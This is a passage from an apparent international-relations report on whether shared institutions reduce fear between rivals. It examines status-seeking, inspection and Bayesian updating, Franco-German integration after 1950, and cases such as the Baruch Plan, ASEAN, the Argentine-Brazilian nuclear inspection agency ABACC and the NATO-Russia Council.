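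One of Jervis's examples comes from a Politburo transcript, which is better evidence than an interview because the speaker wasn't addressing foreigners. In December 1981 Mikhail Suslov, the chief Soviet ideologist, argued that Moscow had done too much work for peace to reverse its position by sending troops into Poland, and he mentioned Leonid Brezhnev's visit to West Germany. In Johnston's terms this looks more like social influence than persuasion. The Soviet leadership also had other reasons to stay out, including its war in Afghanistan.

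In a passage that Nau quotes, Schweller treats trust as a cause of lasting institutions rather than a result, arguing that Western institutions last because the industrial democracies already share goals and trust each other. Jervis accepts that it is hard to separate an institution's effect from that of its leading members' policies, and that scholars may assert, without demonstrating, that institutions socialise states.

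### Standing among peers

A state may resent an international order because others deny it the rank it thinks it deserves. Deborah Welch Larson and Alexei Shevchenko develop this idea in *Status Seekers* (2010), drawing on social identity theory, a psychological theory of how people respond when their group has low standing. They argue that such a state can adopt the practices of the leading states in the hope of joining their club. It can instead compete with them directly, usually by building military power, or seek distinction in another field, as a mediator or the source of a new idea about world order.

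How a rising state pursues status depends partly on whether established powers will accept it into their group. If they keep it out and it considers the status ranking unfair, competition becomes more attractive. If they recognise it as a peer, it has less reason to overturn an order in which it already ranks highly. Larson and Shevchenko apply this argument to China and Russia after the Cold War, and conclude that both would cooperate more with the United States if Washington took their wish for great-power status seriously.

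In an earlier article, *Shortcut to Greatness* (2003), Larson and Shevchenko read Gorbachev's foreign policy in a similar way. They see it partly as an attempt to win the Soviet Union prestige for creating a new kind of world politics, since it could no longer keep up as a conventional superpower. The same Soviet concessions therefore support two accounts. Kydd models them as evidence of what Moscow wanted, while Larson and Shevchenko look at what it hoped to get in return.

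West Germany offers some support for the status argument. Jervis attributes its lack of nuclear weapons largely to NATO and the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group, where non-nuclear members discuss nuclear policy with nuclear-armed ones. Together these met many of West Germany's needs for security and status. But because American protection and a role in these discussions both came through NATO, it is hard to isolate how much the role mattered by itself.

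Critics of recognition reply that it can increase the ambition it is meant to satisfy. Rank is relative, so a state that has become an equal may start comparing itself with whoever is first. Its leaders may also conclude that pressure won them the seat and that more pressure would win further concessions. In 1935 Britain agreed that Germany could build a navy 35% as large as the British one, setting aside the limits imposed after the First World War and treating Hitler's government as a legitimate naval power. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939. Recognition had failed to satisfy him, although he probably had his larger aims before he signed.

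Mearsheimer's theory would predict such disappointments, because he holds that every state would like to be the strongest. Keohane and Martin answer that nobody believes this of Switzerland, Argentina or present-day Britain, and that the United States between the world wars could have expected to become the strongest state but did not try to. So equal standing may be enough for some states. But asking for an equal seat does not show that a state is one of them, because a government that regards equality as a first step will ask for the same seat.

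The status argument is also difficult to test. Russia joined the G8, the club of leading industrial powers, in the late 1990s and lost its place after annexing Crimea in 2014. An opponent of the argument can say that recognition failed, while a supporter can reply that Russia never had real equality because NATO expanded over its objections. The case is consistent with both views unless someone specifies in advance how much recognition should be enough.

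Giving a state standing in an institution can conflict with getting information about it. Strict inspection reveals the most, but a proud state may find it humiliating, especially if established members are exempt. A forum with no conditions humiliates no one but reveals almost nothing. Reciprocal inspection avoids the insult by giving each side the same rights over the other, provided both have programmes they are willing to show.

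### When closer contact raises fear

If a rival really is hostile, a good institution should make the rival's neighbours more afraid. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It had told the agency that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to visit two suspected waste sites in early 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. By June 1994 the United States was considering air strikes on the reactor complex at Yongbyon.

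The inspectors' findings made other governments more afraid. Under this report's definition of success, that counts against the institution even if the fear was justified. The inspectors are not to blame, since the discrepancy existed before they found it.

Bayes' rule implies that this will sometimes happen. In the example, a rival accepts inspection 55% of the time, which raises the estimate that it is peaceful from 50% to 82%. It refuses the other 45% of the time, which lowers the estimate to 11%. Weighted by how often they occur, the two estimates average to the original 50%. A government that applies the rule correctly can never expect, before the test, that the result will on average make it trust its rival more, because if it had good grounds to expect that, it should already trust the rival more.

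States should be suspicious of an institution that reliably reassures its members whatever the rival is like, unless it also changes what the rival wants. Personal contact is particularly likely to create false reassurance, because Yarhi-Milo found that leaders rely heavily on their impressions of each other. After meeting Hitler at Berchtesgaden in September 1938, Neville Chamberlain came home believing that Hitler would keep his word.

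## Did shared institutions make France fear West Germany less after 1950?

Supporters of inclusion cite West Germany more than any other case. French fear of West Germany fell a long way between the late 1940s and the mid-1960s, and shared institutions probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. French officials had come to see the Soviet Union as the greater danger before those institutions existed. The French public warmed to West Germany only after 1956, by which time American troops had been in Germany for more than a decade.

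### Sharing the Ruhr

At first, France tried to keep Germany weak. German armies had invaded France three times in seventy years, and many French officials believed that no country could wage war without strong coal and steel industries of its own. In March 1946 Jean Monnet, who ran French economic planning, published a plan under which the Allies would limit German steel output and send France an extra 20 million tons of German coal a year. According to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier, the plan failed because the United States wanted stronger defences in Europe. In 1947 it insisted that German output rise to the French level, and made Marshall aid to France conditional on French agreement.

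Robert Schuman, who became foreign minister in 1948, concluded that force could not stop Germany from threatening its neighbours again, since two victories had failed to do so. On 9 May 1950 he proposed putting all French and German coal and steel production under a common High Authority (the full text is in the European Union's *Schuman Declaration May 1950*). Governments would appoint independent people to the High Authority, with equal representation, and its decisions would bind France, Germany and any other members. Schuman said shared production would make war between the two countries "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

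Schuman also gave peace as a reason in a personal letter to Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor. This makes the reason more believable, because some historians suspect that such talk in public was meant to persuade sceptical voters to accept economic reform. Schuman wrote that many French people still feared Germany would attack once it had recovered. He argued that rearmament of any kind would show up first in higher output of coal, iron and steel, so joint control of these industries would calm France. The other members would notice early if Germany began to prepare for war, and would have some power to stop it.

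France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg set up the European Coal and Steel Community in 1952. Its High Authority could supervise prices and sales, tax coal and steel firms, and lend them money for new plant, but it did not take over the mines and mills. It used its powers to break up cartels in the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, and to make efficient producers, mostly German, compensate less efficient ones elsewhere.

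West Germany gained a good deal from the plan, which promised to end Allied limits on its coal and steel production. Adenauer also thought there was no better opportunity to remove French doubts about German intentions. The plan raised West Germany's rank too. Seven years after Germany's surrender, it had as many votes in the Community's council of ministers as France or Italy, and more than Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg.

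These votes restrained West Germany only later, as its economy grew and its votes did not. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier compare each large country's share of the votes with its share of the members' combined economy. In 1952 West Germany's share of the votes was 9 percentage points below its share of the economy, but France's was 12 points below, because the small countries had extra weight. By 1995, after reunification and several enlargements, the German gap had grown to 16 points and the French one had shrunk to 7. This matches the binding model, which requires votes to stay fixed while power shifts.

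The Community was less successful at containing German steel. In 1955 Derek Bok, an American lawyer, assessed its first three years. He found rapid expansion, mergers and rising investment, which he thought must worry anyone who had hoped for containment. The furnaces also remained on German soil, where a determined government could have seized them, so war never became materially impossible. If the Community reduced French fear, it did so by making a German decision to fight less likely or easier to detect.

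### The army that France proposed and then rejected

In September 1950, three months after North Korea invaded the South, the United States asked for ten West German divisions to help defend Western Europe. *Severe Blow to France*, a newspaper report from that November, describes the dismay in Paris. The dismay came partly from fear of German soldiers, but many French people also took the request as a sign that Washington now meant to rely on West Germany instead of France.

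René Pleven, the French prime minister, responded in October with a plan for a European army. The European Defence Community would have had a common budget and a European defence minister, with power to buy weapons, run military schools and decide where troops were based. German soldiers would have served in units with soldiers from other countries, so West Germany could not have acted alone without first building an army of its own. Members would have had no veto for fifty years. The foreign ministers of all six countries signed the treaty, and four parliaments approved it.

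On 30 August 1954 the French National Assembly rejected the European Defence Community treaty by 319 votes to 264, although France had proposed it. Both sides argued about security against Germany. Supporters warned that the alternative was a new Wehrmacht, as Hitler's armed forces had been called. Opponents replied that the treaty's guarantees were too weak to restrain a rearmed Germany for long. Time quoted Charles de Gaulle, then out of office, as saying that France "is still an ally of Russia in case of German menace".

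Two years of joint control over coal and steel had not removed the fear. But fear of Germany was only one reason for the vote. The treaty would have absorbed much of the French army too, and de Gaulle's followers objected to that loss of independence. The Communists opposed any Western army directed at Moscow.

Klein's 1954 report for a US Senate subcommittee, *Report on European Mission*, called the French vote a "stunning blow" to American hopes for a united Western defence. The allies found a substitute within two months. The Paris Agreements of October 1954 ended the occupation of West Germany and brought it into NATO and the Western European Union, an enlarged version of a 1948 defence pact between Britain, France and the Low Countries. West Germany promised not to produce atomic, biological or chemical weapons, and put its forces under NATO's integrated command. It also accepted a limit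 on troop numbers that it could exceed only if the Western European Union's council agreed unanimously, which gave France a veto. Britain, which had refused to join the Defence Community, promised to keep four divisions and a tactical air force on the continent.

This bargain involved less integration than the Defence Community but came with a stronger guarantee. West Germany would have a national army, and American and British forces would stay alongside it. The National Assembly approved the agreements on 30 December 1954, four months after rejecting the Defence Community, and they took effect in May 1955. French deputies apparently accepted a guarantor in place of pooled control. They also had less choice than in August, since hardly anyone still believed that a French refusal would keep West Germany disarmed.

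### When did French fear fall?

French officials' private statements and French opinion polls suggest very different dates.

Creswell and Trachtenberg (2003) argue in *France and the German Question, 1945–1955* that French officials came to fear Germany less well before 1950. In April 1945, de Gaulle told the American ambassador that the Soviet Union might well take over the whole continent. In September, his foreign minister, Georges Bidault, called the German danger a "convenient myth". France still publicly demanded that the Rhineland be separated from the rest of Germany, but by then its leaders no longer expected to get this. Creswell and Trachtenberg argue that the demand gave them a respectable excuse for blocking a central German government, which they feared Moscow would dominate. They could not voice this fear openly because the French Communist Party belonged to the governing coalition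 until 1947.

In February 1948 George Marshall, the American secretary of state, sent word to Paris that fear of Germany as a major threat was out of date. Schuman, then prime minister, agreed. So did Bidault, who told the ambassador that the Soviet Union was a menace and Germany was not one "at this juncture".

French ministers wanted American help when they said these things, so they had a strong reason to stress the Soviet danger. But Creswell and Trachtenberg also use French documents that are harder to dismiss. An internal Foreign Ministry note of November 1950 recorded that France and the United States already agreed on the principle of German rearmament. Most French military leaders had favoured it since 1948. Jules Moch, the cabinet member most hostile to it, told a defence committee in December 1950 that the error to avoid was rearming West Germany before Western forces were ready.

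Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier disagree with this account, at least in emphasis. They say that France and its smaller neighbours worried far more about German militarism than about the Soviet threat. If the Soviet Union had been the main concern, France could have accepted ten German divisions in NATO. Instead it proposed the European Defence Community, and went ahead after Britain and the United States warned that the plan was badly suited to stopping the Soviets.

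Both accounts can be largely right, because they concern different periods. An official who thought Germany was harmless "at this juncture" could still worry about what it would do in fifteen years. French leaders in 1950 faced a commitment problem, since West Germany could not yet prove how it would behave once it had recovered. They had already stopped fearing an early German attack, so shared institutions can't explain that change. The institutions might explain why officials came to worry less about later decades.

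The French public changed its mind much later. The polling institute Ifop questioned 1,202 people in March 1955, and its *Les Accords de Paris* (2018) reprints the results. Ifop's *La sympathie des Français à l'égard de différents peuples* (2012) contains polls from 1962 and 1963. *French public opinion and foreign policy* (1964), by Roland Sadoun, then Ifop's director, compares French approval of West Germany in 1956 and 1964.

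| Date | What the French were asked about | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| August 1954 | The Defence Community | 32% for, 33% against |
| March 1955 | Whether Germany would soon rebuild an army in any case | 71% yes, 9% no |
| March 1955 | Whether the Paris Agreements ensured satisfactory control of that army | 11% yes, 35% no |
| 1956 | Approval of West Germany | 12% |
| September 1962 | Whether France's closest ties should be with Germany or Britain | 40% Germany, 25% Britain |
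| January 1963 | Whether the new Franco-German treaty was desirable | 61% yes, 14% no |
| 1964 | Approval of West Germany | 53% |

The March 1955 answers show that the new arrangements had done little to reassure people before they took effect. A fifth of respondents said that Allied control of the German army would be ineffective or impossible, and some recalled how Germany had evaded such controls between the wars. Ifop printed seven comments from respondents who trusted the controls, three of which cited other countries' forces. One said that the United States was there to exercise control, another that American, British and French troops in Germany could do it, and a third that the German army was "drowned" in several others. The other four gave different reasons, such as the chance for organisations to monitor weapons and troop numbers. Ifop did not report how common each reason was.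 None of the printed comments mentions the Coal and Steel Community, though a question about an army might not have brought it to mind.

Agreement to the Paris treaties is a poor measure of trust in West Germany. Only 32% of respondents favoured the treaties, but 37% wanted the upper house to ratify them, because some people who disliked the terms or had no opinion of them thought it best to complete the process.

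In 1956, only 12% of the French approved of West Germany, although the Coal and Steel Community had operated for four years and West Germany had belonged to NATO for one. By 1964, 53% approved. Approval is an imperfect measure of fear, because people can dislike a country that doesn't frighten them. Still, a public that wants its closest ties with a neighbour probably no longer expects it to invade. Some doubts remained in September 1962, when 28% of Ifop's respondents thought President de Gaulle was going too far in his rapprochement with Germany.

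In *Ghosts in the Neighborhood*, the political scientist Walter Hatch charts French views of West Germany using polls that Richard Merritt and Donald Puchala compiled in 1968. He argues that West Germany won over its neighbours by proving itself a reliable partner in regional institutions, and that this mattered more than apologies or trade. Such a reputation takes years to build, so the delay is consistent with his argument.

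Much else changed in those eight years, though. France returned the disputed Saar region to West Germany in 1957, tested its own atomic bomb in 1960, and had a president who made a public show of friendship with Adenauer. French opinion of the other major powers also improved over the decade, according to Sadoun. By 1964, even the Soviet Union had as many supporters as opponents in France, for the first time in ten years, even though the two countries shared no institution like the Coal and Steel Community. Part of the improvement in French opinion of West Germany may therefore reflect lower international tensions.

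The comparison with Britain better supports the institutional explanation. The French thought better of Britain than of West Germany in 1956, but by 1964 they rated Britain ten points lower. Both countries belonged to NATO and the Western European Union, but only West Germany belonged to the Community. That suggests the Community helped, although de Gaulle was also courting Adenauer while keeping Britain out of the Common Market.

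### The Soviet Union and the American army

The political scientist Sebastian Rosato argues that Western Europe's governments integrated mainly to balance Soviet power, and secondarily to balance one another. If so, a shared enemy produced both the institutions and the calmer relations, and the institutions contributed little to the calm.

A common enemy does not explain why Western Europe needed anything more than an alliance. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni points out that states can combine their armies against an outsider without putting their coal mines under a joint authority. Integration also continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. These are good reasons to think France and Germany did not need a Soviet threat to keep cooperating. They don't show that the two countries would have started cooperating without one, and French records from 1945 to 1950 suggest that the threat made it much easier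 for France to treat West Germany as a partner.

The Soviet threat also increased French fear of West Germany in one way, because it was why Washington wanted German divisions. Without it, West Germany might have stayed disarmed for much longer.

American protection is harder to rule out as an alternative explanation. Creswell and Trachtenberg argue that American forces would stay in western Germany as long as Soviet forces occupied the east, and that their presence protected France against both the Soviet Union and Germany. West Germany relied on the same forces to keep the Soviets out, so it could hardly attack France without losing that protection. The American troops would also have been in the way.

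Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier reply that few people in the early 1950s foresaw how long the United States would stay. They add that France often criticised NATO, which would be odd if it relied on NATO to restrain Germany. The lack of foresight explains well why French leaders wanted something besides the American presence in 1950. It explains less well why the public was calmer in 1964, since by then the Americans had stayed for nearly twenty years.

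France was never in the Community without an American army in West Germany, so the two effects cannot be separated directly. The nearest thing to a test came in 1954, when France rejected a deeply integrated military institution and then accepted a German army under American command. Britain stayed out of the Community until 1973 and preferred to contain Germany through its alliance with the United States. If British fear of Germany fell as fast as French fear did, NATO may have been enough to reduce it, at least for a country protected by the Channel.

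### A smaller and weaker Germany

The West Germany that joined these institutions was much less powerful than the Germany that had invaded in 1940. The three western zones had about 45 million people in 1945, not many more than France. The Allies also reserved powers over West Germany's foreign policy and defence from 1949 to 1955, which Merritt (1980), in *Political Perspectives in Germany*, calls its years of semisovereignty. West Germany had no army and no legal right to raise one during the first three years of the Coal and Steel Community, so its peaceful behaviour then is very little evidence of the Community's effect.

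Byun (2021), in *Regional security cooperation against hegemonic threats*, puts more weight on the balance of power within the partnership. Byun argues that whether countries facing the same powerful enemy cooperate eagerly or hold back depends on how evenly matched they are. When one partner has far greater resources, much of the coalition's extra strength will come from that partner's larger forces and greater freedom to use them. The weaker partner then has reason to delay, because helping the coalition also helps a neighbour that may later dominate it.

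Byun tests this on French policy towards West Germany between 1945 and 1965, using primary documents and recent historical work, and finds considerable support for it. France shared West Germany's interest in stopping the Soviets but repeatedly stalled. The imbalance arose partly because French troops were committed elsewhere. Byun notes that 23% of the French army was still tied down in Indochina in December 1954, just as West Germany was about to start building its own army.

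This fits Schuman's position in 1950, when he told the Americans that he accepted German divisions in principle but wanted NATO to build up its own forces first. Byun's argument also helps explain why France pooled coal and steel but not armies. A joint steel authority gave France influence over German industry, whereas the Defence Community would have added German soldiers to the alliance under guarantees that many French deputies distrusted.

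Byun's finding counts against the idea that membership itself ended French fear. France belonged to the Community for most of those twenty years, yet its governments still judged military proposals by how they would affect German power. The alarm in Paris over reunification in 1989 and 1990, which Jervis described, also counts against it. By then, Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Verdier observe, hardly anyone took the threat of another war seriously, and people feared the economic power of the German central bank instead. Forty years of shared institutions, American protection and partition had ended the fear of invasion, but French leaders still cared about Germany's size.

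### Prosperity and democracy

In the historian Alan Milward's explanation, fear of Germany plays a much smaller part. As Eilstrup-Sangiovanni summarises it, depression, war and occupation had left most West European states so weak that they had to rebuild themselves. Governments needed to provide jobs and welfare to win back their citizens' loyalty, but their economies were too interdependent for any of them to do that alone.

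The details of the Community are hard to explain by trade alone. When Britain proposed a wider free trade area in 1956, West Germany had strong economic reasons to accept, because 70% of its exports went to countries outside the six. Adenauer sided with France anyway, and said he would do so whatever it cost the German economy. French, German, Italian and Belgian industrial groups had also opposed the Coal and Steel Community. Their opposition is weaker evidence against Milward than it may seem, because he explains what governments needed, not what steelmakers wanted.

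Even if Milward is right about why governments built the Community, it could still have reduced fear, since an institution designed to supply cheap coal may also reassure a neighbour. The founders' motives are evidence of what they feared in 1950, but only weak evidence of what later calmed their voters.

West Germany was also a democracy, and by 1964 it had had elected governments for fifteen years. One respondent in 1955 trusted the new German army because young Germans were no longer militaristic. In 1950, however, French leaders could not know that West German democracy would last, and they had seen an earlier German democracy collapse in 1933. West Germany built its record as a democracy at the same time as its record as a member of shared institutions, so the French evidence cannot separate their effects on French fear.

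### Germany in the League of Nations

That earlier democracy had also belonged to an institution with France. Germany joined the League of Nations in September 1926 and received a permanent seat on its Council, like those of Britain and France. Germany's foreign minister, Gustav Stresemann, shared that year's Nobel Peace Prize with his French counterpart, Aristide Briand, and the two met regularly at Geneva.

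French fear eased somewhat but remained strong. France withdrew its last occupation troops from the Rhineland in June 1930, five years ahead of schedule. But that January, its parliament had voted to fund the Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications along the German border, which suggests that the government did not expect lasting friendship.

The League demanded little of its members. It controlled none of their industries or armies, and any of them could leave on two years' notice. In October 1933, less than nine months after taking office, Hitler's government announced that Germany would leave, and it lost almost nothing by doing so. In 1935 it reintroduced conscription, and in March 1936 it sent troops into the Rhineland, which treaties required Germany to keep demilitarized.

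Under the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy promised to defend the Franco-German border against attack from either side. But the last British troops left the Rhineland in 1929, and neither country used force when Germany sent troops into it in 1936. The main difference from 1955 is that neither guarantor had an army in place to carry out its promise.

The League period weakens the claim that standing among peers is enough to make a state safe for its neighbors. Germany had a higher formal rank in the League in 1926 than West Germany had in NATO in 1955. It still bitterly resented its unequal status under the Treaty of Versailles, which strictly limited its armed forces but not France's. West Germany accepted limits on its own forces in 1954 as part of a bargain that restored most of its sovereignty. Consent may have made those limits easier to live with, but too much else differed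 between the two cases for the comparison to show it.

Easy exit is also only part of the explanation. Hitler would probably have left the Coal and Steel Community too, since a government bent on conquest would not have stayed for the sake of shared steel markets. Germany in 1933 was undivided, had no foreign troops on its soil, and did not depend on France's allies for protection. It was also in the middle of the Depression, which helped bring Hitler to power and could not have been prevented by any League rule. Regular meetings, high rank in the League and an elected government did not secure peace in those conditions. The League case cannot show which of the missing conditions would have changed the outcome.

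### Which European conditions mattered?

In this list, a condition "mattered" if French officials or voters gave it as a reason at the time and French policy was consistent with that. It "probably mattered" if the evidence is less direct. Conditions marked "not shown" were present, but the French record gives no way to separate their effects from those of the other conditions.

1. An outside guarantor kept troops in the rival's territory. This mattered. Some of the French respondents who trusted the controls on the German army cited those troops, and the National Assembly accepted a West German army only with American and British forces beside it.
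2. France and West Germany faced an enemy that French leaders considered more dangerous than Germany. This mattered at the start. Cooperation continued after the enemy disappeared, so it was not needed indefinitely.
3. The rival was divided, and under occupation until 1955. This mattered, since French leaders saw the advantages of partition in the 1940s and were alarmed when it ended.
4. The members pooled control of an industry that both considered essential for war. This probably mattered. Schuman expected it to calm France, and the French government let German heavy industry recover within the Community after failing to suppress it, but no poll or official record isolates the effect.
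5. The rival accepted limits on its own weapons and troop numbers. This probably mattered to French deputies, who had rejected the Defence Community partly because its guarantees looked inadequate. Few voters thought the controls were good enough.
6. The rival had equal standing with France. It mattered to West Germany, which had a reason to join. As a way of reducing French fear it is not shown, and in the League it was not enough.
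7. The rival would have lost something by leaving. For the Coal and Steel Community this is not shown, because West Germany never tried to leave. Losing American protection would have been the heavier penalty.
8. The rival was a democracy. This is not shown. Germany was also a democracy when it joined the League, and French leaders had no way of knowing in 1950 that the new one would last longer.
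9. Trade and incomes grew quickly. This is not shown, although it made membership more attractive to all six countries.
10. The arrangement had years to work before a serious crisis between its members. This probably mattered, since most of the French public still did not approve of West Germany after four years of the Coal and Steel Community.

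## What happened when other rivals joined, or were asked to join, the same institution?

France and West Germany had American troops in place and a common enemy to the east, so their case cannot show what membership does for rivals without those advantages. Five other cases help fill that gap: the Soviet Union and atomic energy in 1946, Indonesia and its neighbours, Argentina and Brazil, Russia and NATO, and China and the World Trade Organization (WTO). For each, this section asks how much the institution demanded, whether the rival took part as an equal, what the rival would have lost by leaving, and whether anyone became less afraid. Fear fell in two of the five cases, and in both it had begun to fall before the institution existed.

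### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

In June 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima, the American financier Bernard Baruch proposed to a United Nations commission that an international authority take over atomic energy. The authority would own or manage every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make bomb fuel, and would license and inspect other atomic work. This was pooled control, the deepest step on the scale, and it covered a technology far more dangerous than steel. The American experts who drafted the original plan, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough, because a country that ran its own plants could quickly divert material to weapons.

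Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have to admit surveyors and inspectors while the Americans kept their small arsenal. After the last bomb was gone, American scientists would still know how to make one, while Soviet scientists would have lost the chance to learn by building one. The United States could also expect to win most votes. Of the commission's twelve members, only Poland reliably sided with the Soviet Union, and Baruch insisted that no state could use a veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules.

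Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order, in which states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months. The veto would stay. The United States would have had to give up its one great advantage on trust. In October the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly that the American plan was meant to preserve an American monopoly. The commission approved the plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it got no further in the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

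Each side was asking the other to take the first risk, which is the commitment problem again. West Germany, by contrast, joined the Coal and Steel Community partly to escape limits that the Allies already imposed on its industry, so pooled control raised its standing. The Soviet Union was under no such limits and would have given up a programme that nobody had the power to forbid.

A state that broke away was supposed to face a severe penalty, but punishing a great power could easily mean war, with or without a veto. Dean Acheson, who had chaired the committee behind the original scheme, later wrote that the punishment clause added nothing and was almost certain to prevent Soviet acceptance.

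Better terms might not have helped. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and he was unlikely to let foreigners search the Soviet Union for uranium. But a peaceful government might also have refused these terms, so the refusal was poor evidence of what he wanted. Many American officials still treated it as strong proof of hostile aims.

Fear rose on both sides afterwards, but it was already rising over Iran, Turkey and Eastern Europe. The authority never opened, so it could not have raised or lowered that fear. At most the offer made matters slightly worse, since each government came away with a new reason to think the other was negotiating in bad faith.

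### Indonesia and its neighbours

From 1963 to 1966 Indonesia fought an undeclared war against Malaysia, the Confrontation. President Sukarno believed Britain was using the new federation to encircle his country. Indonesian forces raided Malaysian Borneo and landed on the Malay Peninsula, and in March 1965 Indonesian marines bombed an office building in Singapore, killing three people. Shared membership in the United Nations did not restrain Sukarno. He withdrew Indonesia in January 1965 because Malaysia had won a seat on the Security Council.

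General Suharto took effective power in Indonesia in March 1966, and his government made peace with Malaysia that August. A year later Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). The order matters because ASEAN was founded only after Indonesia's government had changed and the two countries had made peace.

ASEAN required very little of its members. It began with a short declaration and a yearly meeting of foreign ministers, and had no central secretariat until 1976. Leaving would have done Indonesia almost no harm in itself. Suharto had a strong reason to avoid another confrontation, because he needed foreign loans to rescue a ruined economy. But an attack on Malaysia would have scared lenders whether or not Indonesia belonged to ASEAN.

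Indonesia had more than half of the five members' combined population, so the others worried about whether it would treat them as equals. Decisions by consensus gave Singapore, with two million people, the same formal say as Indonesia. In return, Indonesia got a founding declaration that described foreign military bases as temporary. This mattered to Indonesia but not to some of its partners, which relied on British or American protection.

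The smaller neighbours relaxed slowly. In October 1968 Singapore hanged two marines for the 1965 bombing, despite an appeal from Suharto, and a crowd in Jakarta ransacked the Singaporean embassy. Suharto did not send troops or resume the raids. Singapore probably learned more about his intentions from that restraint than from any ASEAN meeting, because the hangings had given him a pretext if he wanted one. Even so, Singapore's prime minister, Lee Kuan Yew, did not visit Jakarta until 1973, when he scattered flowers on the marines' graves.

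Meanwhile Singapore built a conscript army. In 1971 it and Malaysia agreed with Britain, Australia and New Zealand to consult if anyone attacked either of them. When Indonesia invaded East Timor in 1975, Singapore abstained at the United Nations instead of supporting its partner, and it had an obvious interest in the principle that large countries should not take over small ones. Relations with Indonesia improved greatly as measured by armed disputes, but the defence policies of Indonesia's neighbours suggest that some fear remained for years.

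ASEAN may have helped by giving Suharto regular occasions to show that he had dropped Sukarno's policy, and by letting Indonesia lead the region without force. The sequence of events can be explained without assuming that ASEAN did more.

### Argentina and Brazil inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil built a much more demanding institution. Their armies had long planned for war with each other. By the 1980s both countries were enriching uranium in plants that no international inspector visited, and neither had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Neither is known to have built a bomb, but each could see that the other was acquiring the means to build one.

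Relations between Argentina and Brazil began to improve under military rule. In 1979 the two governments and Paraguay settled a dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and in 1980 Argentina and Brazil signed an agreement on nuclear cooperation. An elected president took office in Argentina in 1983, and civilians returned to power in Brazil in 1985. Argentina in 1983 and Brazil in 1987 each told the other privately before announcing that it had learned to enrich uranium. Presidents Raúl Alfonsín and José Sarney then showed each other round the plants. In 1990 a new Brazilian president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the armed forces had dug at a base in the Amazon, apparently for nuclear tests.

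Brazil and Argentina did not agree to set up the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) until July 1991, after twelve years of this. Each government declares its nuclear sites and how much material each one holds. ABACC then sends Argentines to inspect Brazilian sites and Brazilians to inspect Argentine ones. Most of the inspectors normally work in their own country's nuclear sector and work for the agency only during missions, so they know what such a plant should look like.

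Much of the inspectors' work is bookkeeping. Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of uranium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should then have 1,050. The inspectors weigh containers, take samples and find 1,047. If their measurements could easily be off by 5 kilograms, the 3-kilogram gap is no cause for concern. If the margin of error is only half a kilogram, the plant's operator has to explain it. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved the material.

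Inspections can reassure a rival about a programme without handing over its technology, provided the important quantities can be measured from outside. At its enrichment plant in Resende, Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels to protect the design, and relied on measurements of the material going in and coming out. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects both Brazil and Argentina under a separate agreement of December 1991, objected to the panels in 2004 but accepted a partial view.

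Argentina and Brazil were close to equals. They hold equal numbers of seats on ABACC's governing commission, and their nationals take turns as its head. Each accepted the same inspections it asked of the other. If either government had expelled ABACC's inspectors, its neighbor and the foreign suppliers it depended on for nuclear technology would immediately have suspected that it wanted a bomb.

Neither Argentina nor Brazil has had a serious nuclear scare about the other since they created ABACC, their joint nuclear inspection agency, in 1991. But they had little fear of each other left by then, since two governments that still expected to fight would be unlikely to have let each other's engineers inspect their plants. ABACC's contribution was to make cooperation harder to abandon later. Some later presidents of the two countries strongly disliked each other, but each inherited a working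 inspection system and would have had to justify ending it.

Rivals that inspect each other may stop when their relations worsen. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a review of arms agreements for lessons about AI, describes how this happened under New START, the treaty that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces. The two sides paused inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia then refused to resume them, and in February 2023 it suspended its participation in the treaty, citing Western support for Ukraine. The United States revoked the Russian inspectors' visas that June. Both governments said they would keep to the treaty's limits on warheads, but each had lost its best means of checking whether the other did. ABACC, the inspection agency shared by Argentina and Brazil, has never faced a comparable dispute.

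### Russia in NATO's council room

Russia's partnership with NATO was also meant to end an old rivalry. In 1997 the two sides created the Permanent Joint Council, and in 2002 they replaced it with the NATO-Russia Council. Both were places to talk, and neither gave Russia a vote on what NATO did or gave NATO any control over Russian forces.

Pouliot (2010), in *The logic of practicality at the NATO–Russia Council*, used 69 interviews with officials and experts in Brussels, Moscow, Washington, London, Berlin and Ottawa to study how the diplomats themselves saw the relationship. According to a summary of the findings in a roundtable review by Lu, Goldgeier and colleagues (2011), even conservative Russians did not really fear a NATO attack when Pouliot did the interviews in 2006 and 2007, and NATO did not expect a Russian invasion. The two sides had got used to settling disputes by diplomacy,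 but they still mistrusted each other's intentions. Pouliot concluded that they had reached a state of "non-war" that fell short of a secure peace, in which officials would not even think of force as an option.

This finding needs to be read in light of what Russia did next. It fought Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022. It has not attacked a NATO member, so the diplomats have been right so far about that. But in 2022 NATO declared Russia the most significant and direct threat to its members, and Finland and Sweden, which had stayed out of the alliance throughout the Cold War, hurried to join. Officials who worked on NATO-Russia diplomacy every day were in a poor position to predict what a few men in the Kremlin would decide. It is also hard to check how representative these officials were because, as one reviewer complains, Pouliot names none of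 them.

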